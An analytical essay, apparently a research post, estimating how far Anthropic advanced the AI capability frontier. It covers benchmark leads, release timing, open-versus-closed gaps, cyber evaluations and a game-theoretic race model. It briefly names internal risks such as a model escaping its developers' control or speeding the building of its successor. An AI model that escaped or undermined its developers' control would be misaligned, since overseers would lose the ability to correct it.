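Even at face value, these delays apply to only a small part of the record's rise. The record rose by 36.3 points from GPT-4 to Fable 5, and Claude models were first to reach 2.3 of those points. The exercise gives Anthropic an advance of zero at every other level, so its average advance over all 36.3 points is about four and a half days. The same calculation gives OpenAI 52 days, Google less than three days, and DeepSeek, which never set a record, zero.

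Removing one company at a time also hides how much of its lead another company would have supplied anyway. Without both OpenAI and Anthropic, the best model in the world in mid-August 2026 would be Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 157.3 points. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, and OpenAI had passed that level on 5 March, so the two labs together advanced it by 133 days. Removing Anthropic alone would not change the date that level was reached.

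The intervals around these scores are too wide to establish most of these leads. If the errors in two scores are independent and roughly normally distributed, there is a 54% chance that Claude 3 Opus was really better than GPT-4, a 61% chance that Fable 5 was better than GPT-5.5 Pro, and a 73% chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has no interval because Epoch uses it to fix the scale, which shifts the uncertainty to the other models. If two models shared some of their errors, the comparison between them would be somewhat more certain.

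Epoch's revisions are an example of this problem. In mid-June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that, according to Epoch, Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point and given Anthropic its first lead on the index since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the table that Epoch AI published with its July finding, Fable 5 has 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3, so Fable 5 set no record and deleting it has no effect. By September Fable 5 was ahead again, by 0.8. Neither model had changed, but the effect of deleting Fable 5, the largest in the exercise, went from 86 days to zero and back. Opus 4.6's position also changed. In July it was 0.8 points above GPT-5.2 Pro and would have set a record if OpenAI had not released the slightly higher-scoring GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day.

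The gaps between top releases have since become very short. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which scores 164, on 1 September, according to the technology site 9to5Mac, two days before OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Epoch's September scores predate both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Removing Fable 5.2 from the record delays the frontier only if it beat GPT-6 Astra's 166. In that case, the delay is eight days if GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher still, and otherwise it has no end date yet.

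All of this assumes that the other companies would have released the same models on the same days if Anthropic had never existed. That rules out the mechanism behind Campos's estimate of 3 to 5 months, which was that OpenAI hurried because of Anthropic, so an average of four and a half days isn't evidence against his estimate. The assumption also ignores the researchers and chips that Anthropic would have left to its rivals, which would have shortened the delay. The exercise is better suited to the narrower question of how the public record would have changed if Anthropic had withheld particular models and nobody had reacted. In that case, the delay is up to about three months at a few levels and zero at the rest. The result also depends on the index, since Anthropic does better on some other measures.

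### Public dates and internal dates

The other large assumption is that a model's release date is the date when the capability came into existence. A lab always has a model for some time before it sells it. If all labs waited equally long, the wait would cancel out, because only differences between dates matter. If they don't, then

internal lead = public lead + (leader's wait) − (rival's wait)

where each wait is the time between having the model and releasing it. Suppose that Anthropic had Fable 5 for 90 days before releasing it and that OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra for 30. The public lead of 86 days would then be an internal lead of 146 days. With the waits swapped, it would be 26.

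The wait between publishing a model's results and releasing it can be long enough to change the list of record holders. Epoch's July table lists two dates for OpenAI's o3: 20 December 2024, when OpenAI published its results, and 16 April 2025, when it released the model 117 days later. If we use the earlier date, o1 holds the record for three days instead of 104, and Gemini 2.5 Pro never holds it. OpenAI then leads without a break from September 2024 to November 2025, a spell of 432 days, which is longer than GPT-4's. OpenAI may have improved o3 before releasing it, in which case the December model should score lower than the one Epoch measured. Even so, Google's 16 days at the top in spring 2025 came after OpenAI had already announced a better model.

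Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example of Anthropic having a capability before its public release. METR tested the model in March 2026, and in April Anthropic announced that it could find software vulnerabilities on its own. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were already using it to find and fix bugs before its public release. Epoch's September table has no score for Mythos Preview, so in this exercise Anthropic's return to the top is dated to Fable 5 in June. If Mythos Preview would have scored as high as Fable 5, Anthropic had that capability by April, at least four months before GPT-6 Astra's release rather than under three. OpenAI presumably also had Astra in-house before September, which would offset some of that increase.

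Anthropic now releases its strongest model in two forms, which are the same underlying model according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The same model could therefore score differently on a benchmark that includes hacking tasks, depending on which form the testers used. Anthropic also reports that during pre-release testing the models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. The company was therefore benefiting from the model before its release date.

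Which date to use depends on the question. Announcement and release dates suit questions about competition, because rivals can react to a model only once they hear about it, and customers and investors mostly react to what they can use. For dangers that arise inside the company, such as a model that speeds up the building of its successor or escapes its developers' control, the relevant date is when the lab first had the model internally. Outsiders rarely know that date, and a lab that becomes more cautious about releasing models will look slower judging by public dates even if its research has not slowed.

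## How much does the answer depend on the measure of capability?

The leads in the previous section all came from one index, and other tests can give very different leads. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, came out on 24 April 2026. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also combines many benchmarks into one score, it equals Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model 66 days older (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On short exercises, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not the best model at hacking even when it was new. So DeepSeek V4 Pro is nine weeks, five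 months or at least seven months behind, depending on the test.

The gap between open and closed models best shows how much the choice of test matters, because analysts have measured it on more tests than the gap between any two labs.

### Timing the gap on 17 benchmarks

A 2026 study compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The researchers set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the release of the first closed model to cross each threshold and the release of the first open model to do so. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so the gap is 4.3 months at any threshold where these were the first closed and open models to cross. The researchers counted each pair of models only once per benchmark, which left about 110 gaps.

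Open models are now 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can look up, and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. In both groups the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

The method compares only dates, so it needs no assumption about how many points the frontier gains in a year. It does need a rule for dating each gap. The 4.3-month gap could describe September 2024, when the closed model reached the level, or January 2025, when an open model matched it. The forward-looking version uses the first date and measures how long open models take to match the best closed model of that day. People usually want to know this, but nobody can yet answer it for recent closed models that open models haven't matched. Averaging only the completed gaps would leave out the slowest catch-ups and make the current gap look too small.

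The researchers therefore use the backward-looking version, which dates each gap to the open model's release and measures how far back we have to go to find closed models as good as today's best open ones. The drawback is that an open model that crosses several thresholds at once adds gaps for thresholds closed models crossed long ago, as well as for recent ones, which can overstate its lag. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, contributed a gap of about ten months on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, although its best score was less than ten months behind the frontier.

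An estimate of Anthropic's advance starts from a Claude release and depends on when a rival matches it, so the record will always be least complete for the newest Claude models.

The method also has a winner's-curse bias, because the first model to cross a threshold often does so partly by luck. Suppose five closed models and one open model would each average 48% on a test, with a standard deviation of two points. The open model has a 16% chance of scoring 50% or more, but the chance that at least one of the five closed models does so is 58%. Benchmark operators usually test more closed models than open ones, so luck is more likely to make the first closed model cross early than the first open one, and the measured gap comes out too long. The researchers point out this bias but don't correct for it.

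The researchers also had to make many judgement calls, because few benchmarks cover every important model. If a missing model would probably have crossed a threshold much earlier, they dropped that threshold. Claude Opus 4.7 first decided which thresholds to drop, and the researchers overruled it only to keep some that it had rejected.

The difference between public and private benchmarks is harder to interpret. Like Epoch, the researchers suspect that developers of open models tune them to the public tests, which would make the gap on those tests look shorter than it is. They think the gap on real work is probably even longer than on the private tests, though they call this speculation.

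However, the gap on private tests could also be too long. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. Contamination also favours closed models, because OpenAI had access to problems from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and the ARC-AGI questions have passed through the labs' servers during testing. So 8 to 10 months is more likely to be too high than too low for the private tests themselves, but it may still be too low for work that no test covers.

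### Other measures of the same gap

| Measure | Latest gap | Earlier gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | Shortest in January 2025 |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | Shortest in January 2025 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months | 3 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months | 9.8 months |
| AISI's hacking tests | 4 to 7 months | 6 to 10 months |

Both the size of the gap and whether it is growing or shrinking depend on the measure. Epoch AI put the average gap at three months, or 7 points, in late 2025 and has found a gap of four months since January 2026, which is a slight widening. But AISI found that the gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, and on the Artificial Analysis index it has fallen by almost two-thirds since DeepSeek V3 came out in December 2024.

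AISI's range of 4 to 7 months comes mostly from one model. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short exercises, such as finding and exploiting a single weakness. Opus 4.6 was four months older. In the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. AISI also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or just loses track of a long plan.

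AISI compared the models at equal numbers of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An attacker with a fixed budget might care more about price. At the developers' advertised rates, one run of the network attack costs about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Results in these simulations generally improve with more tokens, so the open models would probably have trailed by less if AISI had compared them at equal cost.

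### The slope problem

A fixed gap in points also becomes a shorter gap in months when the frontier speeds up. By Epoch's estimate, the frontier on the ECI rose 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year after, so a lab that stayed three points behind would have gone from 4.5 months behind to 2.4.

Progress on other measures sped up by different amounts. Epoch AI finds that the growth rate of METR's time horizon rose by only 40%, in October 2024. If a lab stayed the same distance behind the frontier in capability, its delay in months would therefore fall by nearly half on the ECI but by less than a third on the time horizon, where the drop would also come half a year later.

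Estimates of a lead are least reliable when the trend is flat. For nearly a year, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, barely rose. Then Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis published about four weeks after the model was announced, converts that score into a lead of ten months over the trend. But OpenAI had audited 138 of the test's 500 problems and found that about 82 had defects that could make a correct solution fail. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score at most 83.6%, so Mythos Preview must have solved more than half of the faulty problems, perhaps because it had seen the expected answers during training. Most of the ten months therefore comes from a long plateau followed by a suspicious score.

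### What one number leaves out

Epoch AI has also tested how much information an index loses by reducing a model to one number. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the ECI. This technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then further sums that account for what remains.

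The first sum gives every benchmark a positive weight and captures about half of the variation. It is close to what the ECI measures, since models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The second sum gives high weights to agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work, in which a model acts over many steps. It gives negative weights to video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics problems. The five highest-scoring models on the second sum are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 last.

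An index that averages many kinds of test can make Anthropic appear to have reached a given level of agentic skill later than it did, and a given level in mathematics earlier than it did. The deletion exercise in the previous section gave Anthropic an average advance of about four and a half days on the ECI, and would probably give a longer one on agentic tests alone. Epoch's comparison of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 is consistent with this, since Astra leads Fable on the index but trails it on software engineering.

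The evidence for this second component is fairly weak. Epoch AI found it only slightly larger than the components that random data would produce, and had to fill in many missing scores from similar models. The analysis also dates from late 2025, and the five most Claude-like models had all come out by May of that year. The ECI is a good stand-in for most benchmarks. Epoch AI finds that its median correlation with each benchmark is 0.90, though its correlation with one of them is only 0.46.

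### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days later. Whether OpenAI had caught up by then depends on the measure of capability.

Epoch's table has no ECI score for Mythos Preview, but *How good is Mythos?* estimates one from Anthropic's published results, using Epoch's code. The estimate is 160.4 with Epoch's choice of benchmarks, or 161.5 with a few additional ones and a better coding test. That puts Mythos Preview one or two months ahead of the trend, with an uncertainty range from one month behind to four and a half months ahead. In Epoch's data from about the same time, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, with an interval from 155.8 to 167.5, so the difference between the two models is within the error.

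Anthropic reported a much larger jump on its own version of the index, which uses a different mix of public and internal tests and includes only Claude models. This version puts Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the figure depends on where that trend ends. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's rate of progress rises by a factor of 1.86 if the trend breaks at Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it breaks at the next model, Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, fell back on the earlier trend, which suggests that Mythos Preview was an outlier.

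METR's time horizon doesn't settle the matter, because Mythos Preview has reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolates from Anthropic's index to a horizon of 87 hours. Starting instead from the estimated ECI and using Epoch's rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling gives a horizon of 24 to 29 hours. Both estimates are consistent with METR's lower bound of 16 hours, although they differ by a factor of three.

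GPT-5.5 also reached the limit of AISI's own time horizon test for hacking. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them. When AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth every time. The two models look equal on this test only because AISI had no harder tasks to separate them.

AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, gives a clearer answer, although that answer changed within weeks. The simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 also finished in three of ten attempts, so it seemed to have caught up in 16 days.

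But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten, which no other model had done. With so few attempts, a difference this large in Anthropic's favour would occur nearly one time in five even if the newer version and GPT-5.5 were equally good at The Last Ones.

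The newer version matters more because it is the one that Anthropic's partners used. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a "Cyber-ECI". On this measure, the newer version is seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 is three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. If the earlier trend had continued, the industry would have reached GPT-5.5's level in late July and Mythos Preview's in early November, so GPT-5.5 was still about three and a half months of progress behind Mythos Preview.

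A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* pooled the available hacking tests and put Mythos Preview only three weeks ahead of the trend, a slightly smaller lead than GPT-5.5's. Its strongest evidence was the CyberGym benchmark, on which Mythos Preview scored 83% and GPT-5.5 scored 82%. Epoch now suspects that the best models have almost reached the highest meaningful score on that test. Epoch's later estimate is more convincing because it uses the version of Mythos Preview that partners received and two newer tests that are still hard for the best models, but its interval is wide, and the lead could be as short as three months.

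Even this lead applies to only part of hacking. Epoch finds a large jump in exploit development, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack, but is unsure whether there was a similar jump in finding weaknesses. In May, 21 large organisations reported far more serious software flaws than usual, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million of free usage to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget.

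Results on ordinary benchmarks are just as mixed. *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos* (Buntz, 2026) compares the two companies' published scores. The models are about equal on a graduate-level science test and on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. On SWE-bench Pro, a more carefully built test of fixing software, Mythos Preview scored 77.8% and GPT-5.5 58.6%.

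| Measure | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5, 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| ECI (outside estimate) | 1 to 2 months ahead of trend | Level within the error |
| Anthropic's version of the index | 5 to 7 months ahead of earlier Claude models | Not included |
| METR's time horizon | At least 16 hours | Tasks too short to compare |
| SWE-bench Pro | About 3 months ahead of trend | Well behind |
| The Last Ones, early version | 3 of 10 attempts | Level, 3 of 10 |
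| The Last Ones, partners' version | 6 of 10 attempts | Behind, 3 of 10 |
| Cyber-ECI | 7 months ahead of trend | 3 months ahead of trend |

### Choosing a measure

The measure should match the capability that someone worries will arrive early. For automated hacking, the relevant tests are exploit development and the network attacks, on which Anthropic's model was ahead by perhaps several months in spring 2026. Long software tasks come closest to testing whether AI could take over AI research. The ECI suits questions about general progress, and the same model led on it by weeks.

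*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes two steps that any measure of capability relies on, one from the test score to the skill the test is supposed to measure, and one from that skill to what we care about. A test can rank two models correctly even if both steps are imprecise, but a claim about the speed of progress also requires equal differences in score to represent equal differences in what we care about.

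Even a relevant test can give the wrong number of months. Once the best models get nearly everything right, a large lead looks like a tie, as it did on CyberGym. Scores that developers report themselves can also distort the estimate. In the open-and-closed study, only six of the 17 benchmarks had one independent tester that ran every model the same way. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 70% of the scores came from the developers' own reports.

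Even independent testers get different results if they run a test differently. On ARC-AGI-2, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation measured 63% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a gap of 17 points. The benchmark's organisers got about 69% for Opus 4.6. Combining their figure with the government's score for DeepSeek would give a gap of about 23 points and overstate DeepSeek's delay.

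## Did rivals move faster because of the lab?

The deletion exercise held rivals' release dates fixed and put Anthropic's average advance at about four and a half days. If rivals released their models sooner because of Anthropic, its advance could be much larger, and no comparison of benchmark scores would show it.

A rival can release a finished model early by cutting short its testing, polishing or safety review. It can also put more people, chips and money into the next model to finish it sooner. An early release makes a capability public sooner, but only by as long as the company would otherwise have held the model back, and it doesn't necessarily bring the next model forward. Faster development advances the frontier both inside and outside the company. For a dangerous capability that is still years away, faster development matters much more, unless an early release brings in money that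 then pays for faster work. Campos and Karnofsky disagreed on this point.

### Telling a reaction from parallel work

The clearest evidence is the date the rival began training, because a lab can't have trained a model in response to a release that came after the training started. Labs rarely publish these dates, so outsiders usually have to go by the gap between releases. Training, refining and testing a large model takes months, so a rival that releases one within two or three weeks of the lab's release must have had it nearly ready. GPT-5.5, for example, came out 16 days after Claude Mythos Preview. Saini and Wang write in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that Anthropic rolled out Claude Opus 5.5 to keep pace with OpenAI after GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic may well have wanted to keep pace, but Opus 5.5 came out 19 days after Astra, so Anthropic must have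 been building it before Astra appeared.

The gap is a weaker guide than it used to be. Developers now get much of a new model's improvement from further training of an existing one, which can be faster than starting from scratch, and OpenAI set three records in eleven weeks in early 2026. A gap of two or three months could therefore fit either explanation. A short gap also doesn't show why the rival started. A lab may begin a project because it has heard that a competitor is working on the same thing, in which case it reacts before the release that people would name as the cause.

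Internal documents can show a change of plan directly. After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". According to the memos described in Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*, OpenAI paused work on advertising, shopping tools, health agents and an assistant called Pulse so that staff could improve ChatGPT. Teams joined daily calls, and managers encouraged people to transfer temporarily. OpenAI was plainly reacting to Gemini 3, but GPT-5.2 Pro, which took the record back from Google, came out only 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI must already have built most of it, so the code red can't explain why the model existed, though it could have brought its release forward and sped up later models.

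Statements by staff are the easiest evidence to get, but they are the hardest to weigh because people who describe a launch years later know how it turned out. Companies would also rather say they acted for their users than out of fear of a competitor, so an admission that rivals pushed them to move faster is more believable than a denial.

### ChatGPT and the Claude that Anthropic held back

OpenAI's staff argued about when to release ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November 2022. Techyes (2024) reports that GPT-4 was already in development, so waiting to build the chatbot on the better model would have made sense. Some staff also wanted a more polished product because they had seen other companies' half-finished bots fail. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier that year, and hardly anyone had noticed.

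The New York Times reported that some team members feared competitors would reach the market first with a new wave of bots. Altman and his co-founder John Schulman pushed to launch ChatGPT early, and Schulman had the deciding vote. The staff who described this said the two men wanted to get AI into people's hands quickly. The summary in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* says Altman wanted to beat competitors and see how people would use the product. OpenAI's announcement, as Longterm Wiki summarises it, mentions only that the company wanted feedback from users.

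In 2023 the journalists Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that rumours had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and that OpenAI's leaders then told staff to launch one within weeks. This is the best evidence for Campos's claim that Anthropic hurried OpenAI, because it concerns Anthropic specifically and not competitors in general. It also answers the objection that Anthropic had no public product at the time, since OpenAI's managers could react to a model they had only heard about.

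It's still hard to say how much the rumours mattered. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told CNBC that executives spent a whole meeting on whether to release ChatGPT. According to OODA Loop, he recalled that some of them doubted it was worth their time, that the company was short of chips, and that Altman favoured trying it. If the executives had mainly feared losing a race, they probably wouldn't have questioned whether the release was worthwhile.

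If OpenAI would otherwise have launched its chatbot together with GPT-4, then ChatGPT came about 15 weeks early, and Anthropic can't have brought it forward by more than that. If there was a one-in-three chance that OpenAI would have waited without the rumours about Anthropic, the expected advance is five weeks. This advance applies to a product built on a model that OpenAI already had. Campos's claim that GPT-4 also came early needs separate evidence, since the colleagues who wanted to wait for GPT-4 seem to have taken its schedule as given.

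Anthropic's leaders describe the opposite case, in which a lab held back a model and may have slowed its rivals. In March 2023, Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had kept its first Claude, from the spring of 2022, for safety research and began to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk, which implies that Claude had been ahead of them. In a February 2026 interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *People by WTF w/ Dario Amodei* (2026), Dario Amodei said the company had feared that a release would start an arms race and had waited until someone else started it. He thinks that "the world probably gained a few months" and that Anthropic probably lost the lead in consumer AI as a result.

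The dates are consistent with a few months, since at most eight months separate the spring of 2022 from ChatGPT's release. It's less clear that an early Claude would have had ChatGPT's effect. Few people noticed the chatbot OpenAI showed that year, and Anthropic was a small company that most people had never heard of. Amodei was also answering a question about whether anyone should believe his company's stated good intentions, so he had good reason to choose this example. But Anthropic's 2023 statement, written three months after ChatGPT's release, supports the main fact.

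Amodei and Campos could both be right, because they are comparing what happened with different alternatives. The first and last dates in this table are guesses, for illustration:

| Course of events | First chatbot to cause a rush | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude when it is ready | Claude | Summer 2022 |
| What happened | ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 |
| Anthropic never exists | OpenAI's chatbot, with GPT-4 | March 2023 |

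Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back delayed the rush by a few months compared with the first row, but its existence brought the rush forward by more than three months compared with the last. The last row is the right comparison for judging whether Anthropic's founding sped things up. Holding Claude back only reduced that speedup. It also didn't remove the pressure on OpenAI, because OpenAI's staff knew or guessed that Anthropic had something.

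### Google and Microsoft after ChatGPT

The response to ChatGPT is the clearest case of one release changing what rivals did. In January, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) repeated a New York Times report that Google had issued a "code red" over launching AI products and had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its process for assessing and reducing possible harms. A Meta employee said staff there had circulated memos urging the company to approve AI products faster.

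ChatGPT sped up approval, the step between having a model and releasing it, at both Google and Microsoft. Google already had a language model, LaMDA, that it had kept from the public, and it announced its chatbot Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney came out at the same time and ran on an OpenAI model. Neither company had time to train a large model from scratch, so both relied on technology that already existed. ChatGPT also put pressure on Google's safety review.

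There is less evidence that ChatGPT's release sped up Google's research. Google first held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 31 March 2025, 28 months after the release. It might have taken even longer without ChatGPT, and some of its work in those years would have made OpenAI move faster without setting a record. But anyone who thinks ChatGPT greatly accelerated the frontier has to explain why Google, the most alarmed competitor, took so long to pass OpenAI.

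If Anthropic caused ChatGPT to appear early, it is responsible for part of this effect, and its share depends on how much earlier ChatGPT appeared. If ChatGPT came five weeks sooner because of Anthropic, Google's alarm also came about five weeks sooner. Most of Google's response would have followed a later ChatGPT too, so Anthropic isn't responsible for all of it.

### Two coding models on one day

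On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Neither company can have built its model in response to the other's. One may have chosen its release date because of the other, but that could have moved its launch only by as long as the finished model had been waiting. The zero-day lag between the releases therefore doesn't measure how fast rivals copy each other.

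The pair may still share a cause. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets Claude write and run software on its own, launched publicly in mid-2025. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that within six months it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Anthropic's total annual revenue rate grew from $1 billion in December 2024 to $9 billion a year later, and passed $47 billion by the end of May 2026, when investors valued the company above OpenAI. By February 2026, OpenAI had had more than half a year to see how well a coding agent could sell, long enough to move researchers and chips towards coding.

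That gives OpenAI a strong motive, but it doesn't show that OpenAI changed course. OpenAI had released a coding model called Codex in 2021, the year Anthropic was founded, so its interest in coding predates Claude Code. OpenAI's code red in December 2025, two months before GPT-5.3-Codex, was a response to Google and aimed to improve ChatGPT, though coding was not among the projects OpenAI paused. Dated plans from mid-2025 that moved staff or chips to coding and gave Claude Code as the reason would nearly settle the question. The revenue figures can't, because OpenAI might have expanded its coding work anyway as its models became good enough to be useful.

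Anthropic's prospectus gives some evidence of how rivals affect Anthropic. Companies file a prospectus before selling shares to the public in the United States, and misleading investors in one can bring legal liability. Based on Anthropic's, thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company won't slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can "close the loop", meaning that its AI systems build their successors. Prospectuses tend to dwell on what could go wrong, so this one may overstate the fear. But if OpenAI's managers think about Anthropic in the same way, Anthropic's presence affects how hard they push research as well as when they launch products.

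### Why an extra lab could make the others race harder

The economist Gan (2026) models this reasoning mathematically in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a future "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, so it doesn't describe the events of 2022 to 2026. Each lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research, a fixed share that it chooses to capability research, and the rest to serving customers.

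More capability research gets a lab to the end sooner but raises the risk of a catastrophe, which would wipe out every lab's business regardless of where it started. Going slower lowers that risk because safety research has more time to build up before each new level of capability. At the end, one lab wins a prize for commercial leadership, and a head start improves a lab's odds of winning it. With three labs, one that is a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are tied.

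Suppose every lab took one month longer. Call the resulting fall in the industry's total hazard V (hazard is risk added up over time, and small amounts of it are roughly probabilities). Now let one of N labs delay by a month on its own. It does three things to its prospects:

- It lowers the total hazard by only V ÷ N, since the others carry on as before.
- It gets its reward a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate, r.
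- It loses some of its chance at the prize, which costs it κ(N − 1)π ÷ N, where κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to win.

The lab accepts the delay only if the first is at least as large as the other two together. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a rule that binds every lab, no lab's odds change and every lab gets the full fall in hazard, so a delay only has to satisfy V ≥ r. With three labs and Gan's numbers (r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075, π = 0.5), a racing lab accepts a month's delay only if it cuts hazard by at least 8.25 percentage points, compared with 0.25 points under the common rule.

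Adding a lab makes restraint harder for the others to justify, through both terms. Each lab now accounts for a smaller share of the danger, so its own restraint improves safety less, and it has one more rival from whom it can win the prize. The prize becomes a smaller part of the total as N grows, but (N − 1)π still rises.

| Labs | Cut in hazard needed for a month's delay | Compute spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
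|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 3, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

By the first section's measure, the third lab advances the frontier by nearly ten months at the end of the takeoff, and the fourth lab by a little over three. Removing a competitor has a far larger effect here than in the deletion exercise because the remaining labs slow down.

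Gan then asks how much of the danger comes from the contest for the prize. The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. If the prize no longer rewards speed, the chance falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. But if each lab first has to count all the danger its own research adds, the chance falls to 33%, and the contest explains the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts a third of the danger gives three times the weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize. Averaged over the two orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 69% when it is removed first, 20% when it is removed second, and 44% on average.

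Gan says these are illustrations, and the size of the contest partly follows from his assumptions. He assumed that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on research and chose the κ that makes them do so, rather than estimating κ from how companies behave. The prize therefore includes any speed that the discount rate and the shared danger don't explain. If labs also race because of rivalry between countries, or because their founders want to be first, the model counts that as part of the prize. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, slowing down helps only because safety research makes later systems less dangerous. When Gan switches that learning off, even the common rule doesn't slow anyone.

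The ten-month figure depends most on how hazard is divided among labs. Gan's baseline keeps the industry's total hazard the same however many labs there are, as long as they all do the same amount of research. He also considers giving each lab a fixed hazard, which seems closer to the truth, since every extra lab is one more place where something can go wrong. A racing lab then needs a cut of 7.5% with two labs and 8.25% with three. Interpolating between the research shares in Gan's paper gives about 20 months for two labs, which shrinks the third lab's advance from ten months to about two. A fourth lab would make the others race slightly less hard, but the total risk would still go up.

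Gan's model also gives each new lab its own computing power. It therefore leaves out the chips and researchers that rivals would gain without Anthropic, so it overstates how much they would slow down.

The effect is smaller if a lab slows down but stays in the race. When one of the three cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the rule would achieve. Gan's baseline lies exactly on the boundary between rivals slowing down and speeding up in response to a small cut. They slow down if the prize is somewhat larger and speed up if it is somewhat smaller, so whether modest restraint by Anthropic would slow its rivals or speed them up depends on the size of the prize, which nobody has measured.

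## How quickly do a lab's methods spread to the others?

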